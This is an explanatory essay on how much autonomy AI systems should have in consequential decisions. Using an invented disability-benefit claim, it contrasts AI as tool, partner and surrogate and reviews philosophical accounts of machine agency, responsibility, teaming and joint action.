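# How Much Autonomy Artificial Intelligence Should Have in Decisions: Tool, Partner or Surrogate

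## Three ways a machine can take part in a decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take part in decisions about credit, hiring, medical treatment, bail and military targets. How much of a decision people should leave to them is a normative question in the ethics and governance of AI. Evidence about what a system can do is relevant but not enough to answer it. The question matters most for consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect someone's health, liberty, livelihood, rights or safety. A system can take part in such a decision as a tool that a person uses, a partner that shares the work of deciding, or a surrogate that decides on someone's behalf.

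An invented case shows how these roles differ. A 52-year-old roofer with a damaged spine claims a disability benefit, which the law grants to people who cannot do regular work of any kind. The public agency that handles claims has licensed an AI system from a software company. The roofer's 140-page file contains hospital letters, a physiotherapist's notes, a form he filled in himself and a report by the agency's doctor, who thinks he could manage a desk job.

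In one version of the case, the system summarises the file and an official decides. She reads two pages instead of 140, looks up the letters that seem to matter, weighs the agency doctor's opinion against the surgeon's, and grants or refuses the claim. The system is a tool because it contributes to the decision while a person forms the judgment and makes the choice. A tool can still change the result. If the summary leaves out the physiotherapist's remark that the roofer cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, the official may refuse a claim she would otherwise have granted.

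Now suppose the official and the system each assess the claim and then resolve their differences. The system rates the roofer fit for desk work. The official disagrees, citing the physiotherapist's remark, and the system lowers its estimate. The system also flags a hospital letter that the official had mistaken for a duplicate. She rereads it, sees that it reports some improvement, and changes her own view. The outcome is a two-year award with a review at the end. Here the system is a partner because it shares a goal and part of the deciding with a person, and each adjusts to the other. Averaging two separate scores would not make the system a partner, because neither assessor would adjust to the other.

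Finally, suppose the system reads the file, applies the rule and sends the letter, and the official sees the claim only if the roofer appeals. The system is then a surrogate, a word the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers applied to computers. A surrogate decides or acts on someone's behalf, within set limits, without that person making each choice. Here the system acts for the agency, not the roofer, although his income depends on the outcome.

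Research on human-AI decision-making contains similar divisions. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) distinguishes AI that assists a human decision-maker, AI that works as a peer of equal status, and AI that decides while humans supervise. Its peer category is looser than partnership as defined above, because it includes arrangements that adopt whichever answer comes with the higher confidence. *Who Does What?* (2026) places 17 roles for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, on a spectrum of control over the decision. The three roles used here are coarser, but they separate the cases that matter morally: a person judges each claim, a person and a machine judge it together, or no person judges it unless someone complains.

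Millions of people already have a modest surrogate in the form of an AI agent. This is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as sending an email or making a payment. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent books travel, fills in forms and negotiates, and keeps working after the user closes the app, but asks before it sends an email or buys anything. Mastercard now lets such agents pay retailers and settle parking tickets. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard video in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent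 $400 to create and run an advertising campaign.

Software tools show the same trend. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools that connect agents to other programs. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, and 90% of the downloads were for software work. Most tools that take such actions support medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, though financial transactions are a fast-growing exception.

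### Developer, principal, user and decision subject

The benefit case involves four parties, and speaking of "the human" as if there were only one causes much confusion. The developer is the software company that built the system. The principal is the person or body the system acts for, here the agency. The user is the official who works with the system. The decision subject is the person about whom the system or the official decides, here the roofer.

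The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* recommends asking about AI what risk analysts ask: who is exposed to a risk, who stands to benefit and who takes the decisions. With a shopping agent, the principal and the user are normally the same person, who also bears most of the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing. The benefit claim divides these roles between the roofer, who bears the risk of a wrong refusal, and the agency, which chose to automate and saves on salaries. A permission that seems harmless in a shopping agent may therefore need a much stronger justification in a benefits office.

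*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. In the surrogate version of the benefit claim, the agency's intake software might forward each new file to the system, so no human would use the system until an appeal arrived.

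Developers also have their own interests. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, as Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). A shopper using the agent wants the best product at the lowest price, while Meta would earn money from the sale. The fee is a reason to check whether the agent favours sellers, though it does not prove that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats handing decisions to an agent as the end point of online manipulation, since there is no need to manipulate a person who no longer makes the choice.

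### Autonomy in machines and in people

The word "autonomy" covers at least two properties that a machine might have. Operational autonomy, the engineering sense, is the degree to which a system is set up to act without human involvement. The system that sends out refusals by itself has a lot of it, while the system that waits for an official to request a summary has little.

Moral autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by reasons one can call one's own, and philosophers have traditionally tied it to responsibility. In *Autonomy*, a chapter on self-governing AI, Wheeler begins with three criteria from the philosopher Margaret Boden: whether an entity's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, whether those mechanisms arise from within instead of from an outside design, and whether the entity can reflect on them and change them. Machines can satisfy each of these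 to some degree. Wheeler argues that full autonomy also requires an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it as evidence comes in. Whether a machine could ever do so depends on unsolved problems about selfhood and perhaps consciousness.

A benefits system can refuse ten thousand claims a week without any of this. High operational autonomy is therefore not evidence that a system can deserve blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responsibility implies autonomy, but a system can have technical autonomy without raising any question of its own responsibility.

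The autonomy of the people involved is a separate matter. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, describes human autonomy as the effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are one's own. A person's values must not be the product of manipulation, and she must have the freedom and the real options to act on them. Prunkl argues that a person need not lose autonomy when a machine acts without her. If Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and choose what he likes, she keeps her autonomy because she delegated the task freely and knew what she was agreeing to. The same reasoning applies when the delegate is an AI system.

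Unlike Sarah, the roofer did not delegate the decision. The agency did, and its consent cannot stand in for his. Prunkl accepts that automated decisions can undermine the autonomy of people such as loan applicants by closing off options that matter to their lives. She attributes this to how institutions use the systems, not to the systems running unattended. This seems right for a single decision, since a careless official who wrongly refuses the claim harms the roofer just as much as a system that does. Her view is less reassuring across thousands of decisions, because an error in an unattended system can recur in every similar file before anyone notices.

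Prunkl also points out an ambiguity in a popular principle that Floridi and Cowls call "decide-to-delegate". Under this principle, humans should freely choose which decisions to give to AI and be able to take them back, but it is unclear which humans should have this control. If it is the operators, the agency has already complied. If it is citizens or the people affected, the agency may need to get public consent or let the roofer ask for an official from the start.

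### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from decisions about what a system can do, although people often assume that more capable systems are more autonomous. They distinguish autonomy from capability and agency. Capability is how well the system performs. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only an impetus to act. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency, so an agent that can only call a calculator has little agency compared with one that can browse the web, run code and write documents. Autonomy is the extent to which designers have set the system up to operate without its user.

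A system's capability and its operational autonomy can vary independently. The benefits system would have high capability but low operational autonomy if it read medical files better than any official but had to stop for approval before requesting a record, before scoring the claim and before drafting a letter. A twelve-line script that rejects every unsigned form and runs all night unsupervised would have almost no capability but a great deal of operational autonomy. It could still deny the roofer his benefit if he was physically unable to sign the form that day.

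Stein observes that an agent's configuration determines its autonomy, whatever tools it has. Voice assistants such as Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, while the coding agent Claude Code can complete many steps from one prompt. Users can also set Claude Code to skip requests for permission.

Autonomy and capability tend to rise together in practice, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records that some of the schemes that rank autonomy by numbered levels tie the higher levels to advances in capability. A system that fails at every third step is of little use unattended, but once it stops failing, supervision starts to look like a waste of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy predicts that development will move towards higher autonomy because the larger productivity gains depend on it. These savings and gains are incentives to remove the approval step, but someone still chooses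 whether to remove it.

### One model in three roles

The software company could supply the same model for all three versions of the roofer's claim, with only the instructions, the permissions and the agency's office rules changed. The model's role depends on these arrangements, so a product's name or technical description does not reveal it. Feng and colleagues work through a comparable thought experiment in which the model, its tools, the computer it runs on and the user's request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI all stay the same. In one arrangement, the user plans the research and the AI agent suggests search terms. In another, the two divide up a plan that both can edit. In a third, the agent does the research itself and consults the user about its direction.

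A system's role can also change while its software and settings stay the same. If the official has sixty files due by five o'clock and signs whatever the system recommends, the system is acting as a surrogate, even if the agency's procedures call it a tool. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, describes a milder case. In healthcare, systems suggested diagnoses and clinicians kept the final authority, so the study classes the systems as assistants. In management, some systems also only supported decisions, but the study classes them as managers because organisations expected staff to start from the system's recommendation. Whether the official's signature counts as a decision can also matter legally, because Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation concerns fully automated decisions.

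To identify a system's role, one has to look at what the people around it can do, including whether an official has time to read the file and whether a supervisor would back her if she disagreed with the system's recommendation.

This raises the normative questions of whether to hand over the decision at all and, if so, on what terms. Someone might oppose handing it over even to a system that makes fewer mistakes than officials do, because they believe the state owes a sick man the judgment of another human being. Delegation means handing over a task along with some authority to decide how it is done, so an agency that delegates must settle how much discretion the system has, meaning which choices it may make without an official's approval. The agency must also settle how officials check the system and who answers to the roofer for a wrong refusal.

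The answers affect each other. Suppose the agency lets the system grant claims by itself but sends every proposed refusal to an official, who reads the file and makes a fresh decision. The system is a surrogate when it grants a claim and a tool when it recommends a refusal. A critic who objected to letting the system decide the roofer's claim might accept this arrangement if the objection was to a machine refusing it.

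## AI as a tool of the person who decides

An old and common view of technology holds that machines are instruments and only people act. Philosophers call this the instrumental view. It fits the official who reads a machine's summary of the roofer's file and then decides for herself. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), defends a version in which machines have moral importance but are not moral agents.

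### Why Johnson denies that computers are moral agents

Johnson begins with a standard philosophical account of action. On this account, behaviour is an action, and so open to moral judgment, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states such as beliefs and desires, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause the outward event.
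4. The event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, meaning a being that it can help or harm.

Computers meet the last four conditions. If a computer sends a signal that switches off a life-support machine, its internal states cause an outward event that harms someone. But Johnson holds that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and that even if the term were stretched to cover their internal states, they would still lack an intending to act.

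Johnson explains this missing element with two men, John and Jack. Both believe Mary is about to do something terrible, want her to stop, and see a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. Since their beliefs and desires are the same, Johnson attributes the difference to John's intending to shoot, which he forms freely. She thinks moral responsibility makes no sense without this freedom.

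Defenders of machine agency reply that some computers are also free in a sense, because nothing fixes their behaviour in advance. They cite neural networks, which learn from data and can behave in ways their programmers do not understand. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. This is the weakest step in her argument, because ignorance is a reason to suspend judgment, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents. Many philosophers also think that freedom is compatible with determinism, so they would not look for it in an undetermined act of intending. Defenders of the instrumental view could claim only that nobody has shown any existing system to form intentions freely, but later evidence could overturn that claim.

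### Designer, system and user

Johnson does not think machines are morally neutral. Although computers lack intendings, she says they have intentionality, meaning that their design directs them at certain results. The designer of a search engine builds it to turn typed words into a list of pages, and it stays ready to do so whoever uses it. A user then runs it for her own purpose. Johnson calls the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user a triad, and because she wants moral evaluation to cover all three, she calls computers "moral entities".

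In the benefit case, the software company decided what its system would treat as evidence of fitness for work, the system applies that design to the roofer's file, and the official asks for a summary and relies on it. The design may be at fault if the summary favours hospital letters over physiotherapy notes, but the official bears at least some of the fault if she signs after two minutes. Johnson's triad has no separate place for the agency, which bought the system and set the official's workload, so an investigator who used only the triad could overlook the agency even though it has the most power.

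A hammer also has intentionality in Johnson's sense, because someone designed it to drive nails. But a carpenter has to swing the hammer and sees where each blow lands, whereas a program can keep running after its user has left and may produce outputs its designer did not specify. Johnson's examples are a landmine that kills a child years after a battle and a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods. In time, neither the designer nor the user of that program may know exactly how it works. Johnson replies that the designer and user are engaging in "risky behavior" and that the program still acts only together with them. The problem of responsibility gaps is whether they would also deserve blame for a harm they could not foresee.

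These examples show that her argument settles little about delegation. No soldier judged that this child should die, and nobody chose each infected computer. The landmine and the program are instruments in Johnson's sense, but they are not tools in the sense used here, because no person makes the individual choice. The same triad is present when the benefits system refuses the roofer's claim without a person reviewing it. Anyone who argues that a person should judge every claim needs a further premise about how people ought to build and use machines.

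### The case for keeping AI a tool

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be "servants you own" and that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. Despite the title, she is not defending the ownership of persons. She counts as a robot anything artificial that turns perception into action in the real world, including a digital assistant that listens and talks.

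Bryson begins by noting that people design, manufacture and own robots, and determine a robot's goals either directly or by choosing how it will learn. She argues that treating such a machine as a person misdescribes it and can do harm. Individuals may give it time and money that would do more good for other people, and institutions may use it to avoid responsibility. Her example is an unstaffed railway station. When a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. The company has saved a salary, but passengers can no longer demand the help a reasonable employee could give, only what a ticket machine can do.

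Bryson would assign blame for robots as the law ordinarily does for other tools. The operator is at fault for damage unless bad manufacturing caused the malfunction, in which case the maker may be. She therefore opposes any legal or public-relations arrangement that lets people blame the robot. *Should robots be electronic persons or slaves?* discusses a European parliamentary motion that suggested such an arrangement, a status of "electronic persons" obliged to make good any damage they cause.

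In a 2016 addition to her blog post *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) agrees that nobody should own a moral subject. But she argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects. This argument does not depend on Johnson's claim about what computers can never be. Bryson's chapter turns her conclusion into a duty for builders, who should mass-produce robot bodies and back up robot memories so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a human or a robot from a fire.

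This makes Bryson's position harder to refute, but it assumes that builders know what they have made. If training produced a machine that could suffer and nobody noticed, the duty not to build it would come too late, and its owner would be wrong to think he owed it nothing. Her argument about blame also permits more automation than the word "tool" suggests. An agency could let its system refuse claims without human review and still accept full responsibility for every refusal. Bryson says that people should speak of machines operating within limits that people set, but that description also fits a well-run surrogate.

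In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can monitor and reflect on its own conduct, which current machines cannot do. She wants a human "at the helm", using AI to pursue their own goals. She also cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build intelligent tools that help people flourish, not proxies for human agency. Her claim about current machines may not be true of future ones, but her recommendation could still hold, since someone might want people to stay in charge even if machines gained these abilities.

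The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a similar recommendation on the history of technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They offer this thesis as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that benefits and harms arise when organisations deploy AI, not when laboratories develop it. Managers, regulators and users therefore have many chances to shape the result. Narayanan and Kapoor also want many of the limits on AI to lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The agency could, for example, withhold the system's permission to send letters.

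Their prediction is more open to challenge than their recommendation. They hold that keeping control requires no technical breakthrough, but *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls this view "deeply wrong". If the critic is right, leaving a system's limits to ordinary management would be reckless, but the reason for wanting people in control would remain and would support stronger measures.

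### Agents without minds

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders reject Johnson's first condition altogether. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer takes into account. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

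- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus. This is not the same as operational autonomy.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another, as a system does when it learns.

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) applies the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability to what a video camera could record in thirty seconds. A rock meets none of them. A pendulum is autonomous because it keeps moving by itself, but it does not interact or adapt. A person meets all three.

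Whether an object counts as an agent can depend on the level at which it is observed. Floridi's example is MENACE, a device that plays noughts and crosses, which Donald Michie described in 1961. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by picking a bead at random. After each game, he removes the beads played if MENACE lost, doubles them if it drew and quadruples them if it won, so losing moves gradually disappear. An observer of one game sees no learning. An observer of a whole tournament sees the play change, and at that level MENACE is an agent. Someone who can also see the boxes and the instructions finds only a fixed procedure for moving beads, and at that level MENACE is not adaptive and so not an agent.

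Floridi defines a moral agent as an agent whose actions can cause good or evil. He imagines two carers, H and W, whom an observer knows only through a security camera and data on how they respond and learn. H kills a patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other is software, but the observer cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents, a view he calls "mindless morality". He agrees that blaming software would be ridiculous, so he separates responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame, from accountability, which means being the source of a moral action. For example, a search-and-rescue dog treats the search as a game, but it is still the source of something good when it finds a lost walker.

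Johnson replies that levels of abstraction are irrelevant to moral agency if they cut a machine's behaviour off from the people who design and use it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) similarly argues that, from the designer's point of view, a program that cannot modify the table of rules that controls it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi answers that neuroscience may one day explain human behaviour at a lower level too, and by the same reasoning no human would be a moral agent. The instrumentalist can respond that the inner workings of software, unlike those of a brain, lead back to people who decided what it should do and put it to use.

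Much of this dispute is about the word "agent". Both sides agree that software does not deserve blame, and Floridi says that calling it a moral agent does not relieve its creator of responsibility. The practical disagreement is about what happens after a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that, for Floridi and Sanders, people can modify or delete a badly behaved system even when they cannot work out which humans were responsible. That would protect the next claimant, but it would not get the roofer his missed payments or an explanation. Floridi compares engineers to the parents of an adult who commits murder, who may bear some responsibility but do not go to prison. The comparison fits the agency poorly, because the agency can restrict its system or switch it off at any time. The instrumental view is better here because it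 keeps attention on the party that can make amends.

### When the tool decides what the user sees

Another objection is that the user may not really be the one deciding, even if machines have no minds. Suppose an employer receives 900 applications for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the first 20 and freely chooses whom to hire from that group. The ranking has already eliminated the other 880 applicants, and no person has evaluated any of them.

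The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek calls artefacts "active mediators" because they help shape what people perceive and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ranking results. It also describes how, when public offices automate decisions on benefits, student loans and taxes, discretion moves from the officials who deal with citizens to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into software.

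Instrumentalists have a good reply on responsibility. Artefacts shape choices without determining them, and people often use them in ways their designers did not foresee. Some drivers, for example, have used an air pump to defeat a lock that requires a breath test before the car will start. Laws, forms and office habits also steer decisions, but people don't regard them as decision-makers. Johnson can go further, because her triad already includes the designer's intentions. Whoever chose to rank applicants by, say, years of unbroken employment took part in rejecting the mother who had spent six years at home.

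But this reply shows that other people control the ranking, while Margaryan's picture requires the recruiter herself to be in charge. A recruiter who cannot see or change the criterion controls only the last step. The software is her tool for choosing among the twenty, but it is the employer's surrogate for rejecting the 880. She could regain some control by setting the criterion herself and by reading a random sample of the low-ranked applications, which might show her suitable applicants the ranking missed.

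### When the user cannot check the output

People use many tools without being able to explain how they work. A doctor may not know the chemistry of a blood test, but she can know how often it is wrong and order a second one if the result does not fit the patient. An official can check a summary by opening the letter it cites. Both have some way to find out that the tool has failed, though automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, may keep them from checking.

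The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes software that judges in several American states use in sentencing and parole decisions to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and reported that they matched actual reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. Whether or not those findings were correct, the investigation also showed that the judges did not fully understand how the software calculated the scores, partly because the method was a trade secret.

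A judge with access to a software-generated score still chooses whether to consult it and how much weight to give it, and she still answers for the sentence. If she treats the score as one uncertain piece of evidence among many and could defend the sentence without it, the software remains a tool. If the score determines the sentence, she is judging whether to trust the software rather than judging the defendant. That may be reasonable when she has good evidence that the software is accurate for people like him, but she is delegating the decision and should justify doing so.

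People can hand over their decisions to AI even when each system is narrow. A commenter in a discussion of *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests that chief executives could defer many decisions to a large number of specialised AI systems. An executive who takes the price from one system, the supplier from another and the redundancies from a third, and can't assess any of their answers, has let the systems decide. An agency that wants its officials to decide claims therefore has to buy software whose output they can check, and give them enough time to check it.

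## AI as a partner in deciding

Even if an official can check a system's output, the system may do no more than prepare her decision. In the partner version of the roofer's claim, the official and the system correct each other. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave an early description of such an arrangement in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He modeled it on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree's flowers, and neither species can do without the other.

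Licklider contrasted symbiosis with "mechanically extended man", in which a person supplies all the direction and the machine only extends his arm or eye. He also contrasted it with systems in which people do whatever engineers failed to automate. An official who spends her day typing up handwriting that a scanner cannot read works in such a system.

In 1957 Licklider tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. He once calculated for several hours to compare six experiments on speech, then saw the answer in seconds. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they involved. He was the only subject, so the percentage proves little, but his point about choosing problems applies to decisions too. An official with 140 pages to read may never ask a question that would take her an afternoon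 to answer.

In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle rare situations for which the computer has no routine. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests them against data, runs simulations and makes simple statistical evaluations of proposed actions. Much of this would make the computer a tool, but it becomes a partner through its exchange with the person, because Licklider wanted it to reveal flaws in her reasoning while she was still defining the problem.

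Licklider expected this division to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most intellectual work one day, and said the partnership might last 10 years or 500. In 1960 he gave computers a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, which AI systems now do well. Anyone who still wants the official to set the criteria for disability therefore needs a reason other than her superior ability, such as her agency's legal authority.

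### From symbiosis to teams

Engineers later took the human team as their model. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and pursue a particular goal. An AI system can belong to a team if it has such a role and works interdependently with the other members. It does not need feelings or a mind to meet this definition.

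Working interdependently is hard. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people who work together often rely on subtle signals to show whether they are still taking part. Drawing on their work, the National Academies list mutual predictability, common ground and the ability to redirect one another among the requirements for teamwork. Common ground means knowledge that each member can assume the others have. The official and the system would lack it if the system assumed she had read the surgeon's letter when she had read only a summary.

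*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, makes interdependence central to designing machines that work more like teammates than tools. For example, a system may need an official's correction before it can score a claim properly, and she may need its warning before she signs. A list of who does which task would not show these dependencies.

Teamwork also requires a shared goal, which can be hard to identify. A review of the 2022 report, also titled *Human-AI Teaming*, quotes the committee's remark that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". In the review's military example, ground soldiers secure a position while pilots destroy a target, so they have different aims but contribute to the same mission. A mismatch in the benefits office could be more harmful. If the developer trained the system to predict what officials decided in the past, while the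 official is trying to apply the law correctly, the two goals will lead to the same decision on most files but to different decisions wherever past officials were wrong.

### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

A taxonomy from the philosophy of technology sorts interactions between people and machines by whether the person and the machine share a goal and whether people fully anticipated the machine's options when they built it.

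In **coordination**, a person and a program have no common goal but take account of each other's activity. For example, a virus scanner may pause when the user needs the computer's memory. The agency might run a program that searches its files for duplicate payments but leaves a file alone while an official has it open. The program and the official are partners only in the trivial sense that they interact.

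**Collaboration** adds a common goal, which people set, but the machine can still choose only among options its designers foresaw. Suppose the official and a program work through the legal conditions for the benefit together. The program prompts her for a missing certificate, and when she enters the physiotherapist's remark about sitting, it returns to the question of desk work. It adapts to her only in ways a programmer has written in advance.

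In **cooperation**, the person and the machine also share a goal, but the machine can do things nobody anticipated. It might learn from thousands of old files that people with the roofer's kind of injury rarely keep a desk job for a year. The official, who had never considered this, checks the records and starts asking claimants how long they can sit.

Collaboration and cooperation both count as weak partnership in this taxonomy. They can also meet the definition of a partner used here, provided the machine takes part in the decision rather than only supplying information. The boundary between them depends on whose ability to predict the program counts. A developer may know every path through a program that the official finds unpredictable, so the official could need the same safeguards in either case.

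**Social partnership** depends on what the participants are. Two officials working on the claim together might have this relationship. The argument for treating it as a separate category starts from Immanuel Kant's distinction between treating someone merely as a means and treating them as an end in themselves. People expect a partner not to treat them purely as an instrument, which is why a partner can betray them. A social partner must therefore be something that others can treat as an end in itself. A machine does not qualify just because people believe it does, and the taxonomy's proponents doubt that a machine without conscious experience could qualify.

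Autonomy is not enough to make a machine a partner. A robot can pursue goals without human input even if those goals are unrelated to anyone else's. Ants and badgers, for example, sustain themselves without being partners of the people nearby. Even full moral autonomy would not be enough, since business rivals have it and are not partners. Partnership also does not require moral autonomy, because people form working partnerships with children and farm animals.

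The farm animal example creates a difficulty because the argument later limits social partnership to conscious agents that are like humans. An ox is conscious but not much like a human. If an ox can be a social partner, human likeness is not necessary, and a conscious machine might qualify without resembling a person. If it cannot, the example no longer shows that Kant's standard is too demanding. Either way, no one has shown that current AI systems are conscious, so we can at most call the benefits system a weak partner.

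### What joint action requires

Partners act together, which takes more than acting side by side. Two strangers on a crowded pavement may adjust their steps to avoid colliding without walking together. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) explains the difference through how individuals plan. A woman who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to find a flight, and cannot also buy a ticket to Paris for the same days. Her plan is incomplete, but it directs her later thinking because she is under rational pressure to find the means to her ends, keep her plans consistent and not reconsider them without new information.

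Bratman argues that shared intention can emerge when the plans of two such people connect in the right way. In his example of two travellers going to Boston, each intends that they travel together, and that this happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. If one needs help with her luggage, the other has a reason to help, because his intention includes her taking part.

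The table applies Bratman's five conditions to the official and the system.

| Condition | What the system can do | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they decide the claim together | Hold a goal and plan steps towards it | Whether the goal is an intention, and whether it includes deciding together |
| Each intends this partly through the other's intention | Wait for her judgment and use it | Whether it represents her intention or only her input |
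| Each intends that their plans mesh and that they respond to each other | Change its estimate and its next step when she corrects it | Whether it intends the fit or merely produces it |
| Each keeps the intention if, and only if, the other does | Stop when she withdraws the file | Whether a programmed stop is enough |
| All this is largely in the open between them | Show its plan and its reasons | Whether those reasons are the ones that produced the score |

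Current AI agents come closest to meeting the third condition, since they can revise a plan after a correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out that Bratman requires each party to intend that the plans mesh, but does not require that they actually mesh. The official and the system could therefore be deciding together while she favours an award and it still recommends a refusal.

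The first condition is harder to meet. A self-driving car can take its passenger home with only the goal of reaching the address, and without the goal of making the journey together. Similarly, the benefits system may aim only to produce an accurate score and treat the official's corrections as more data. A developer could give it the goal of reaching a joint decision, but most uses of AI do not need one.

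Whether the system's goals are intentions depends on one's theory of mind. Functionalists define mental states by their causal role, so they would count a state as an intention if it guides the system's planning the way an intention would. Bratman's account leaves some room for this view, because he allows the more complicated parts of an intention to be implicit in a person's dispositions. Other philosophers reserve intentional action for conscious beings and would say that the system only tends towards a result.

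Bratman's account is also among the most favourable to machines. He holds that acting together does not always involve obligations. The members of a string quartet, for example, could insist that they owe one another nothing and still play together. Margaret Gilbert, his main opponent on this point, holds that joint action requires a joint commitment that binds the parties to each other. If this is right, a system that cannot have obligations to the official cannot decide the claim with her. Accounts based on empathy are stricter still, requiring each participant to experience the other as a conscious subject.

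Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient but not necessary. A system that failed one of them might still act jointly in some other way, so the table cannot prove that partnership with a machine is impossible. The table is more useful for finding practical faults. If the system ignores corrections or hides its next step, the official is not sharing the decision with it under any theory of joint action.

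### Trust and shared understanding

Proponents of the taxonomy would reserve "trust" for social partnership and speak of an AI system's reliability, since the system has no known goodwill. People trust a friend because they believe she means well and will honour an agreement when circumstances change, whereas they rely on a hammer because its head is firmly attached. On this view, the official would ask how often the system is wrong about claimants with spinal injuries, not whether it seems conscientious.

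Some more pragmatic designers of social robots give machines human features to make interaction easier, and think that users can respond to these features without believing the machine has a mind. But a friendly voice does not show how often the system is wrong. Reliability is even harder to judge when people and machines work together, because nobody may have a ready standard for assessing an unexpected result. Measurement is needed to determine whether such combinations decide better than a person or a machine alone.

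Unexpected results can still help people understand something new. In one thought experiment, a rover on an unknown planet avoids the sunlit plain and follows a winding route through the shade. The rover runs on solar power, so the scientists are puzzled, but they let it continue. Months later they discover energy fields that would have drained it on the direct route. The rover helps create this understanding, but its contribution is "blind" because only the scientists grasp what the route means.

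The benefits system could contribute in the same way by finding the pattern about desk jobs. But the scientists could wait for months and risk only a rover. If the official defers to a puzzling refusal, the roofer has no income while someone investigates. An unexplained pattern is a good reason for her to look further into his case, but not to refuse him.

### Collaboration under human supervision

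In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) defends a kind of collaboration between unequal partners. He distinguishes forms of agency by what an agent can do. A basic agent pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, and a principled agent also follows rules. A supervised agent does both under an authority who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and defend or change its conduct. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car is a supervised agent in traffic but not a responsible one.

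Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own initiative. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even if the child does most of the work. The car likewise serves a goal that someone else has set. To show where responsibility lies, he imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The adult is responsible even though the child holds the gun.

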